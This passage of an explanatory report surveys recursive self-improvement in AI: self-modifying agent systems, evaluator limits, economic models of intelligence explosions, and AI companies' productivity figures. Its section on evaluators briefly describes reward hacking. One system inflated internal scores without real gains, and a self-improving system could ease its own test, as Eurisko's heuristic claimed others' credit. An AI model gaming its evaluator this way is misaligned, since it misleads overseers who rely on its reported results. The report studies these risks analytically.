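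3. If it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it continues to search for a better rewrite. The proof therefore has to show that making the rewrite now is better than continuing to search, which stops the machine from accepting a small gain that would prevent a larger one later.

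Schmidhuber acknowledged two limits on the machine. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine has to ignore some rewrites that would help because it cannot prove that they would. A real machine would also miss rewrites whose proofs take more time or memory than it has.

In practice the axioms are a bigger problem. Suppose a rewrite takes two hours of computing and then saves one minute per task. It saves time overall only if more than 120 tasks remain, and the machine would have to prove from its axioms that they do. It would also have to prove that the rewrite saves a minute on unseen tasks. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A tool for running tests may help an AI system write code in one setup but confuse it in another, depending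 on how developers trained the model. Nobody has axioms that can be used to prove how a model with billions of parameters will respond to a new tool.

Better theorem provers would not solve this. *From AGI to ASI* lists a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, as one AI result. That conjecture is an exact mathematical statement, but the usefulness of a software tool depends on what its future users will ask for.

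Schmidhuber thought the limits of provability should not worry us, because if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either". This underrates what people do without proofs. Engineers routinely adopt useful changes based on tests, as do the systems that came after the Gödel machine.

### Language models that write the changes

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), the part that changes is an "improver", a short program that takes another program, asks a language model for better versions of it, and returns the one that scores best. People write the first improver, I₀. Since an improver is also a program, it can then work on its own code:

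Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is a score for how well an improver improves programs for some other task. In the first round, I₀ receives its own code to improve, and the result is I₁. The method assumes that an improver good at improving other programs will also be good at improving itself.

The improvers' average scores on new examples rose from round to round with GPT-4 as the language model but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5. Whether the loop helped or did harm therefore depended on the language model, which, like the scoring rule, the loop could not change. Useful improvements also became rarer when the language model received only an English description of the scoring rule instead of its code.

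AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies a similar idea to almost any program that a computer can score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its loop:

1. A person supplies instructions, a first version of the program, and an evaluator that scores programs.
2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database and gives them to language models, which write modified versions.
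3. It compiles and scores these versions.
4. The best correct ones go into the database, along with some variety so that the search does not settle on one approach too early.

Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so it helped speed up the training of the family of models it depends on. It has also improved data-centre scheduling and simplified chip circuits at Google. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* calls AlphaEvolve's contributions to Google's infrastructure the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development.

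The loop is real, but its effect is small. A 100-day training run would take 99 days. If people and AlphaEvolve cut training time by another 1% for each of the next nine generations of models, the tenth would still take about 90 days to train. The first saving does not make the next one easier to find, except by making training slightly faster. AlphaEvolve also does not rewrite its own search procedure in this loop.

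People also do more of the work than a description of the loop suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that they spent many months working out how to state their goals so that the system would produce valid solutions. Many details of an experiment became clear only after they saw the first results.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

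The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to a program that rewrites itself. It starts from a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that gives it instructions and tools. The agent can run commands and edit files, including those that contain its own software.

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. This agent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
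3. It writes the feature into its software, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

The archive also keeps agents that do worse than their parents, because a change that lowers the score may make a better change possible later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

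Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which asks for changes to existing Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other things, the agents gained a more precise editing tool and began making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

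The language model, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing agents from the archive stayed the same throughout, so all the improvement was in the software around the model. That improvement carried over to another model. When the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

There is some evidence that the agents also became better at improving agents. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the modifications, progress slowed much sooner. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much effort each further gain took. They assumed that an agent that scores higher on programming tasks is also better at modifying itself, since modifying itself is a programming task.

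That assumption can fail because an agent with a high score may still have descendants that perform poorly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers successors including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which therefore evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants.

### A system that also rewrites its improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine has another fixed part, a human-written procedure that turns an agent's test results into an instruction about what to improve. The agent cannot edit this procedure. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can modify both the task agent and itself.

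This matters most for tasks other than programming. An agent that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at editing its own code, so the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption no longer holds. The researchers tested hyperagents on predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, and on designing the rewards used to train a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 rounds, the score for predicting acceptance had risen from 0 to 0.710, and the score for designing rewards from 0.060 to 0.372. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to these tasks by hand reached 0.590 and 0.348. The differences were not statistically significant, so hyperagents did about as well without the manual work.

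The starting score of 0 makes the gain look larger than it was. The first agent scored nothing because its answers were in the wrong format, and part of the early improvement came from learning the format.

Another experiment tested whether hyperagents had become better at making improvements. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on these two tasks and gave them a new task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They kept the meta agent fixed, let it modify task agents for 50 rounds, and measured how much the score rose.

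| What they carried over from the earlier tasks | Gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The task agent only | 0.100 |
| The meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent, which had written itself a way to record scores across rounds and a memory of what had worked and why. Both were useful for the new task.

However, the advantage mostly disappeared in longer runs. When the researchers let the meta agent keep changing as well, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 after 200 rounds and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier experience seems to have given hyperagents a head start, but there is little sign that it raised the scores they could eventually reach. One possible reason is that scores on this task are hard to raise beyond that level, since a grading program designed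 by people scored 0.670.

The language model, the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed, and in the main experiments so did the rule for choosing which hyperagent to modify next. Zhang and colleagues therefore write that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

### What researchers count as recursive

By 2026 there was enough work of this kind for its own event, the Workshop on AI with Recursive Self-Improvement at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026) lists one talk on designing memory for agents and another on whether agents can automate the later stages of training a language model. These are quite different kinds of improvement, and several surveys have tried to classify them.

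The largest, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes. One is what the system improves:

| Subject of the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| The system's behaviour while in use, such as its answers, tools and stored skills | 393 |
| The model's parameters, through training on material it generates | 340 |
| The evaluator | 318 |
| AI research itself | 139 |
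| Theory, limits and safety | 60 |

The other axis is how much of the loop runs without people. A person may review every change, an automatic test may judge the changes while people check the outcomes, or the system may generate, judge and apply changes without human review.

The survey then separates bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves according to a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or the machinery by which it improves. Nearly all of the papers study the bounded kind, mostly with people checking the outcomes. The Darwin Gödel Machine is bounded because its agents cannot alter the benchmark. Hyperagents are harder to classify because they rewrite their machinery but not their criteria.

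This finding describes published research better than it describes the field as a whole, because AI companies do much of the most advanced work and publish only some of it. Two smaller limitations are that one person classified the papers, with the help of keyword rules, and that the sample deliberately includes extra papers on evaluators.

Other surveys define recursive self-improvement differently. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as recursively self-improving if it modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the changed version both for later tasks and for further modifications. This includes agents that only collect notes on what worked. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) would call most such agents "persistent system adaptation" and reserve "recursive development" for systems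 that change how they generate, judge or accept future updates. It also points out that how long a change lasts, how much a system may change, and how much people are involved can vary independently. For example, an agent could update its notes for years without human review and never change how it improves itself.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses "Improver" to mean whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, and counts the Improver among the things a system may improve. In the paper's terms, AlphaEvolve's work for Gemini improves a product, while hyperagents improve part of the Improver.

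### Why the evaluator limits every loop

A loop keeps the changes that its evaluator accepts, so it can only be as good as the evaluator. Suppose a system tries 1,000 changes, of which 10 help. A test that passes all 10 but also passes 2% of the others will accept about 30 changes, two thirds of them useless. A test that wrongly passes only 0.2% would accept about 12 of the same 1,000 changes, of which about 2 would be useless. In a repeated loop, later changes also build on the earlier mistakes.

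Evaluators differ greatly in reliability. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* ranks formal proof checkers highest, followed by running the program and testing it, then trained models that act as judges, and finally a model's own confidence in its answers. The more reliable evaluators apply to fewer tasks. A model can express confidence about anything, including a short story that no proof checker could judge. The survey also finds that the systems with the strongest improvements tend to use the more reliable evaluators, though it presents this as an observed pattern, not a measured law. This pattern would explain why so much of the work is on programming and mathematics.

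The survey describes an experiment in which language models from three companies criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds without any outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, as the models were mostly rewording what they had already written. Adding one verification step in the third round was enough for them to make progress again.

Even a loop with an outside check can raise its score without getting better. A-Evolve-Training, another system in the survey, ran the later training of a language model for several weeks without human involvement. It proposed changes to the data and the training method, ran the training, read the results and decided what to keep. At one point its candidates set record scores on its internal test while their performance on an external target stayed the same.

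In this case the system detected the mismatch and began treating very high internal scores as a warning sign. Its final model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. This result is impressive, but it was possible only because the system had an external target to compare with.

Some researchers now let the evaluator change along with the system. The Red Queen Gödel Machine develops its agents and the criteria for judging them together. A fixed test stops being useful once a system has learned to pass it, but a system that can influence its own evaluator can make the test easier, much as Eurisko's heuristic took credit for other heuristics' discoveries. The survey treats it as an open question whether such evaluators will stay reliable.

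### A stricter criterion

A rising score does not show that improvement is getting easier, so *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes measuring the work each improvement takes. A system shows "positive recursive gain" if it helps build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or that achieves a larger improvement with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires this gain to continue along a sequence of systems, each of which helps produce the next.

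Suppose a system needs 100 hours of computing to produce a successor that makes 10% fewer errors. If the successor can cut its own errors by another 10% in 90 hours, there is positive recursive gain. If it needs 120 hours, the system has improved, but further improvement has become harder. A sequence of 100, 90 and 81 hours meets the criterion over those steps, while 100, 90 and 95 does not.

Each gain has to be measured relative to the system that produced it. A fixed target, such as 80% on a benchmark, could be misleading because it gets easier to reach as a system gets closer to it. The work needed for each improvement also cannot fall indefinitely. If the first improvement takes w steps of computation and each later one of the same size takes at least one step fewer, there can be at most w − 1 reductions. A longer sequence has to involve larger improvements or different information.

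Sunehag shows that a simple search procedure, though not an AI system in any ordinary sense, can meet the criterion for several rounds. The procedure looks for strings of zeros and ones in an unsorted catalogue and sorts the entries into groups as it searches. Later searches start from these groups, so each round makes two more strings quick to find and takes less work than the round before.

None of the AI systems described here has met the criterion in published results. Eurisko's successes came without the measurements needed to check it. The Gödel machine exists only as a design, and its proofs would not guarantee that it met the criterion, because a rewrite can raise expected utility without making the next rewrite easier to find. The Self-Taught Optimizer produced a sequence of improvers with rising scores, but the scores measure how well each one improved solutions to another task,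 not how much work it took to improve the improver again. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, but a comparable improvement to the next Gemini model could still take more work in total.

The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents come closer to meeting Sunehag's criterion. The comparison with an unchanging modifier suggests that the Darwin Gödel Machine's later agents were better at making improvements than its original one. The Olympiad experiment tested this directly for hyperagents, and the evolved meta agent achieved far more in 50 rounds than the original. But the experiment compared only the beginning and end of a run. To meet the criterion, researchers would have to repeat the test for each successor and count the computing used in each round as well as the number of rounds.

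Sunehag's criterion also requires one fixed outer evaluator for the whole sequence, because otherwise the gains would not be comparable. Open-ended recursive self-improvement, as the survey of 1,250 papers defines it, has no fixed external standard. A system that changed its own criteria for improvement could therefore count as open-ended, but nobody could tell whether it was improving without a separate test that the system could not change.

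## When a feedback loop accelerates

When AI helps improve AI, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini, progress may speed up, hold steady or fade. As in Bostrom's ratio, the outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of making further improvements. Economists have measured that growing difficulty in farming, drug development and computer hardware, where maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more research effort. Some of them now apply the same kind of model to AI.

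### The baseline model

An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If a bakery hires 10% more bakers, keeps the same ovens and makes about 5% more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is about 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to describe how AI feeds back into AI research. Their model tracks capability, which is how well trained models perform, and algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. Algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, measured by the computing power needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, an early language model. Cunningham and colleagues hold human labour and computing power fixed, because growth in either could cause a speed-up without any help from AI.

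The result depends on three elasticities:

- *a* is the percentage rise in the flow of new improvements when efficiency is 1% higher and capability is unchanged. In traditional industries the equivalent number is well below 1.
- *b* is the percentage rise in the flow of new improvements when AI capability is 1% higher.
- *c* is the percentage rise in capability when efficiency is 1% higher.

Growth in efficiency speeds up by itself when

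a + b × c > 1

The model multiplies *b* by *c* because efficiency affects capability, which in turn affects the flow of improvements. If *c* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.6, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, which raises the flow of improvements by 0.3%.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate of efficiency is the flow of new improvements divided by the existing level of efficiency. If efficiency is 10% higher but the flow of improvements is only 8% higher, growth slows. If the flow is 12% higher, growth speeds up, which Cunningham and colleagues call "self-sustaining acceleration".

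### Two cases worked out

Suppose *a* is 0.5 and efficiency takes 12 months to double for the first time. With a weak loop, b × c is 0.3 and the sum is 0.8. With a strong loop, b × c is 0.7 and the sum is 1.2. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − sum) times as long as the one before, which is about 15% longer with the weak loop and 13% shorter with the strong one. The table, which gives all times in months, also includes the case with no loop.

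| Doubling | No loop (0.5) | Weak loop (0.8) | Strong loop (1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 17 | 13.8 | 10.4 |
| 3rd | 24 | 15.8 | 9.1 |
| 5th | 48 | 20.9 | 6.9 |
| 10th | 272 | 41.8 | 3.4 |
| First ten together | 898 | 242 | 70 |

The weak loop is below the threshold, so it never makes progress accelerate, but it still shortens the first ten doublings from about 75 years to 20.

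With the strong loop, the times shrink so quickly that all the doublings together, however many there are, would fit into a limited period:

12 / (1 − 0.8706) ≈ 93 months

If this were literally true, efficiency would become infinite in less than eight years. The 50th doubling would take about ten hours, and by the end of it the same computers would do roughly a million billion times as much useful work as at the start. But the possible improvements on fixed hardware must run out at some point, and *a* or *b* would fall as that happened.

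Another obstacle is the time each round of feedback takes. Ord (2026) objects in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the usual equations treat feedback as continuous, although it happens in steps. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound has to travel back to the microphone before it can be amplified again. In AI, people or AI systems have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one round the "generation time". If it stays at three months, only 16 generations fit into four years, and the total gain from 16 finite improvements is finite.

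Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Training could certainly get faster. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) calculate that if the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 10% less time than the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. But they don't expect runs to keep getting shorter forever, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while without becoming infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes it would become infinite.

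### Automation, acceleration and explosion

In these models, full automation does not guarantee the intelligence explosion that Good expected, because the difficulty of research can grow faster than the number of AI researchers.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the second doubling needs six papers and the third needs 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows even though machines do all the research, because the number of papers needed triples each time while the number of researchers only doubles. If the number of papers needed rises by only half each time, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates.

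Progress could be fast at first even if it is slowing. In another example, the first doubling takes only a month, and each later one takes 35% longer than the one before. AI software would still become about 30 times better within a year.

Acceleration is also possible without full automation, because the condition a + b × c > 1 has no term for the share of research that machines do. The loop could accelerate while people still chose the projects and approved the results, as long as each gain in capability made the whole laboratory productive enough.

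*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar threshold from a different model. The ratio of the feedback's strength to the rate at which further progress gets harder works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if the ratio is above 1, and its effects die away if the ratio is below 1. Hiring more people or buying more chips can speed up progress without changing this ratio. A loop can also cross the threshold so gradually that it looks like ordinary progress at first, and it can fall back below the threshold when good ideas in a line of research run out.

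In Burtsev's model, a group of laboratories can cross the threshold together even if none of them crosses it alone. Suppose an improvement of size 1 leads to a further improvement of 0.6 in the laboratory that made it and 0.5 in another laboratory that copies it. Each figure is below the threshold of 1, but they add up to 1.1. Looking at only one company's loop could therefore be misleading about the whole field.

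The term "intelligence explosion" adds to the confusion because researchers define it differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Someone can expect that acceleration while rejecting the idea that capabilities will become infinite in a finite time.

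### Bottlenecks

The two worked cases assume that the elasticities never change. In practice, *b* would probably fall if AI improved but something else that research needs did not. In the bakery, the first few extra bakers help, but once all the ovens are full, another baker adds almost nothing. Economists call inputs like bakers and ovens complements.

Human judgement could limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the other 5%, research would be 20 times faster at most. Eth and Davidson reply that all the researchers would move to the remaining tasks, which would then get 20 times as much human effort. This helps if people can divide the work between them, but it helps less if the remaining task is deciding which idea to pursue, since 20 people do not make that decision 20 times as well as one.

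There is some evidence that AI agents run out of good ideas sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues report an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The comparison is rough because the agents' results came from a single run and the estimate for people came from interviews.

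Experiments need computing power, so adding researchers does not allow more experiments if all the chips are already in use. More efficient software eases this limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. But if the best models keep growing, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. OpenAI could predict some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, though nobody knows how well such predictions would work for entirely new methods.

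Computing power also limits the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found faster algorithmic progress for large training runs, by a factor of about 2.5 a year, than for small ones, by a factor of 1.5. Some new algorithms may therefore be of little use until developers can do larger runs. But researchers may have concentrated on large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If the chip supply stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit the chips they had.

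Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. In mathematics and programming, models can produce their own attempts and learn from automatic checks, but in biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

A loop can also stall because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model takes two steps that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total falls from $100 million to about $50 million, and making that step even cheaper saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts" and think they are very likely.

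Money could relieve some of these shortages. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to make still better models. This second loop could accelerate progress even if the research loop were too weak to do so. It is slower, though, because companies have to build data centres and chip factories.

### Narrow and broad capability

The research loop needs only the abilities that help improve AI, which Cunningham and colleagues call "narrow" capabilities. They call the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy "broad" capabilities. In their model, narrow capability can accelerate while broad capability does not.

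A laboratory could truthfully report self-sustaining acceleration while most employers noticed little change, because reliable evaluators exist for some tasks and not for others. A computer can check whether a new algorithm trains a model faster, but not whether a hospital should reorganize its emergency department. AI might therefore improve extremely fast at optimizing code and proving theorems, and more slowly at most paid work.

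An AI system that was good only at AI research might not stay that narrow. It might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, and developers could use that method to teach it many other things. But an acceleration limited to AI research does not guarantee such a discovery, so it would be weak evidence that AGI was about to arrive.

### Whether software alone could be enough

Much of the debate is about what would happen if AI took over AI research completely and the supply of chips stopped growing. This is the easiest case to analyse, because software improvements can take effect quickly, while a chip factory takes years to build.

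Eth and Davidson reduce the question to one number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also means a larger research workforce, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. They estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the number of researchers grew. Their central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimization.

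These figures cover only gains in efficiency. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate of *r* to between 1 and 4 to allow for other improvements, such as models that can do new things. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and the researchers in this scenario would not. Both adjustments are informed guesses, and they change *r* by more than most of the historical estimates differ from 1. Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software explosion under these conditions at 30% to 60%.

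Chan and colleagues cite more recent estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 18 months of full automation. How long this could last depends partly on how far software is from its limits, a factor Davidson and Houlden include in a later version of the model.

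Whitfill and Wu (2025) give a more sceptical estimate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace computing power with research labour. In their baseline model, the two are good substitutes, so a growing number of AI researchers could make up for a fixed supply of chips. In their other model, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. Labour and computing power are then complements, so the shortage of chips would prevent a software explosion.

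The same data thus support opposite conclusions, depending on an assumption about how large experiments need to be. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The disagreement with Eth and Davidson is therefore mostly about experiments. A better estimate of *r* from historical data would not resolve it, because the supply of chips was growing throughout the period the data cover.

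### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop is already strong enough while people still do much of the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

Their threshold comes from following a small gain round the loop:

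1. Suppose that research effort rises by 1%. Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the calculation assumes that efficiency also ends up 1% higher.
2. Efficiency that is 1% higher raises the ECI by about 0.065 points. This figure comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power.
3. To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least another 1%. A whole point must therefore raise it by about 1 / 0.065, or 15%.

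So Anthropic would have reached the threshold if replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

No one has measured the actual figure, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. They start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming tool Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. This is below 15%, so the loop does not seem to have been self-sustaining over the whole period.

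The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it is the staff's own impression. It also describes help with people's tasks, and research needs more than labour. Based on how much code Anthropic's staff produce, Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the gain for individual researchers is plausibly more than twofold. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. Reaching 15% per point over the whole period would have required a roughly tenfold gain in productivity.

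However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9% per point, but the rate over the last four would be 19%. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect of each point has been growing, so the current figure is probably higher than the average.

The threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on efficiency tripling each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold. With that number, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The threshold would rise if research inputs had grown faster than threefold. This is possible because companies now use far more computing power to run AI agents for their own research, though they don't publish what share of their research budgets this takes up.

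Two of the co-authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues write that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite this same calculation, so their statement does not independently support it.

The rate at which new models improve would not show whether a feedback loop is accelerating progress either. The research group Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Developers were also using more computing power to run models and more reinforcement learning to train them, and either change could have sped up progress without any feedback from AI research. One of Epoch's four measures showed no acceleration. METR adds that capability trends lag because an improvement shows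 up only after developers have built it into a model.

Companies could run more direct tests. The best would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting more cheaply by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

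## How AI companies use and measure recursive self-improvement

AI companies have published little direct evidence on the feedback loop, such as comparisons between research teams with different amounts of labour and computing power. Most of their figures measure how much code their models write and how long their agents run. Since 2025 they have increasingly presented these figures as signs of progress towards "recursive self-improvement" (RSI).

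### How companies took up the term

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that existing AI tools would help people create better AI systems. He said this was not the same as an AI system autonomously updating its own code, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Altman still took full recursive self-improvement to mean a program rewriting itself, and treated AI help for researchers as an early stage of it.

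That autumn OpenAI announced that it aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI defined both goals by the job the system would do, and neither requires a program that edits itself. In December OpenAI wrote in a blog post that RSI could be dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

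In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it called its first to be "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's engineers had used early versions to find errors in the model's training, manage its deployment and interpret test results. This is RSI only in the feedback sense, because an unfinished version of the product helped people to finish it.

Accounts of Anthropic's work in May and June 2026 used "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in two different senses, which could lead readers to opposite conclusions about whether it had begun. In May the company reported early signs of AI "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called this process recursive self-improvement. In June Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, defined RSI as an AI system being able to design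 and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and added, "We are not there yet".

Other organizations soon adopted the term. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of RSI in today's systems and reports that the Japanese company Sakana AI opened an RSI Lab. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of a research intern, by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

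The software developer Simon Willison (2026) linked to OpenAI's post on the day it appeared and wrote of RSI, "I think it's their new AGI". He noticed that OpenAI had not spelled out the abbreviation. The comparison is good because the post mentions "rapid RSI" and "aligned, full RSI" without defining either, so readers can't tell what would count as achieving them. But people can try out a model that its developer calls AGI, while RSI happens inside a company, and outsiders depend on what the company decides to measure and release.

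### Who means what

In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list how different people use the term "recursive self-improvement." In their list, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and LessWrong apply it to any feedback from AI to better AI. Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, meaning the percentage gain rises from year to year. Favaro and Clark reserve it for fully autonomous growth.

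Clark does not always use the term that way. In a June 2026 newsletter that Cunningham includes in the survey of definitions, Clark called the autonomous version "maximalist" and distinguished it from the "prosaic" compounding speed-up of whole laboratories. The prosaic version requires more than simple feedback, because each gain has to lead to further gains, but less than the acceleration sense, because those further gains could shrink each time.

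The autonomy sense also covers a wide range of abilities. Cunningham's survey quotes three milestones from Ajeya Cotra of METR. Suppose a laboratory's people and AI systems together find ten improvements a month. AI reaches "adequacy" when it can find any improvements without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow the laboratory more than losing the people would. It reaches "supremacy" when the laboratory would find more than ten improvements a month if the people left. In May, Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. A slow and clumsy system at the level of adequacy would be enough to fulfil that forecast.

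Human work is also different from human oversight. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". An AI system could do all the work of building its successor while people watched it and could stop it. This would meet the definition Anthropic published in June, but it is not what Kaplan wants to avoid.

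### Anthropic's figures

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its attribution method misses some of Claude's work. The figure does not measure who decided what the software should do.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Some of the extra code was also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years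 to do this. Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes did not speed up the company's next model by four years.

Anthropic also polled 130 employees on its research teams in March. The median estimate was a fourfold gain in output, which economists later used to estimate the strength of the feedback loop, but Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. A randomized trial gives good reason to distrust such estimates. METR (2025) found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools made them faster. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the trial is not evidence that AI now slows Anthropic's engineers down. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also criticized the company's staff survey for its sample size, its framing and the coarseness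 of its questions.

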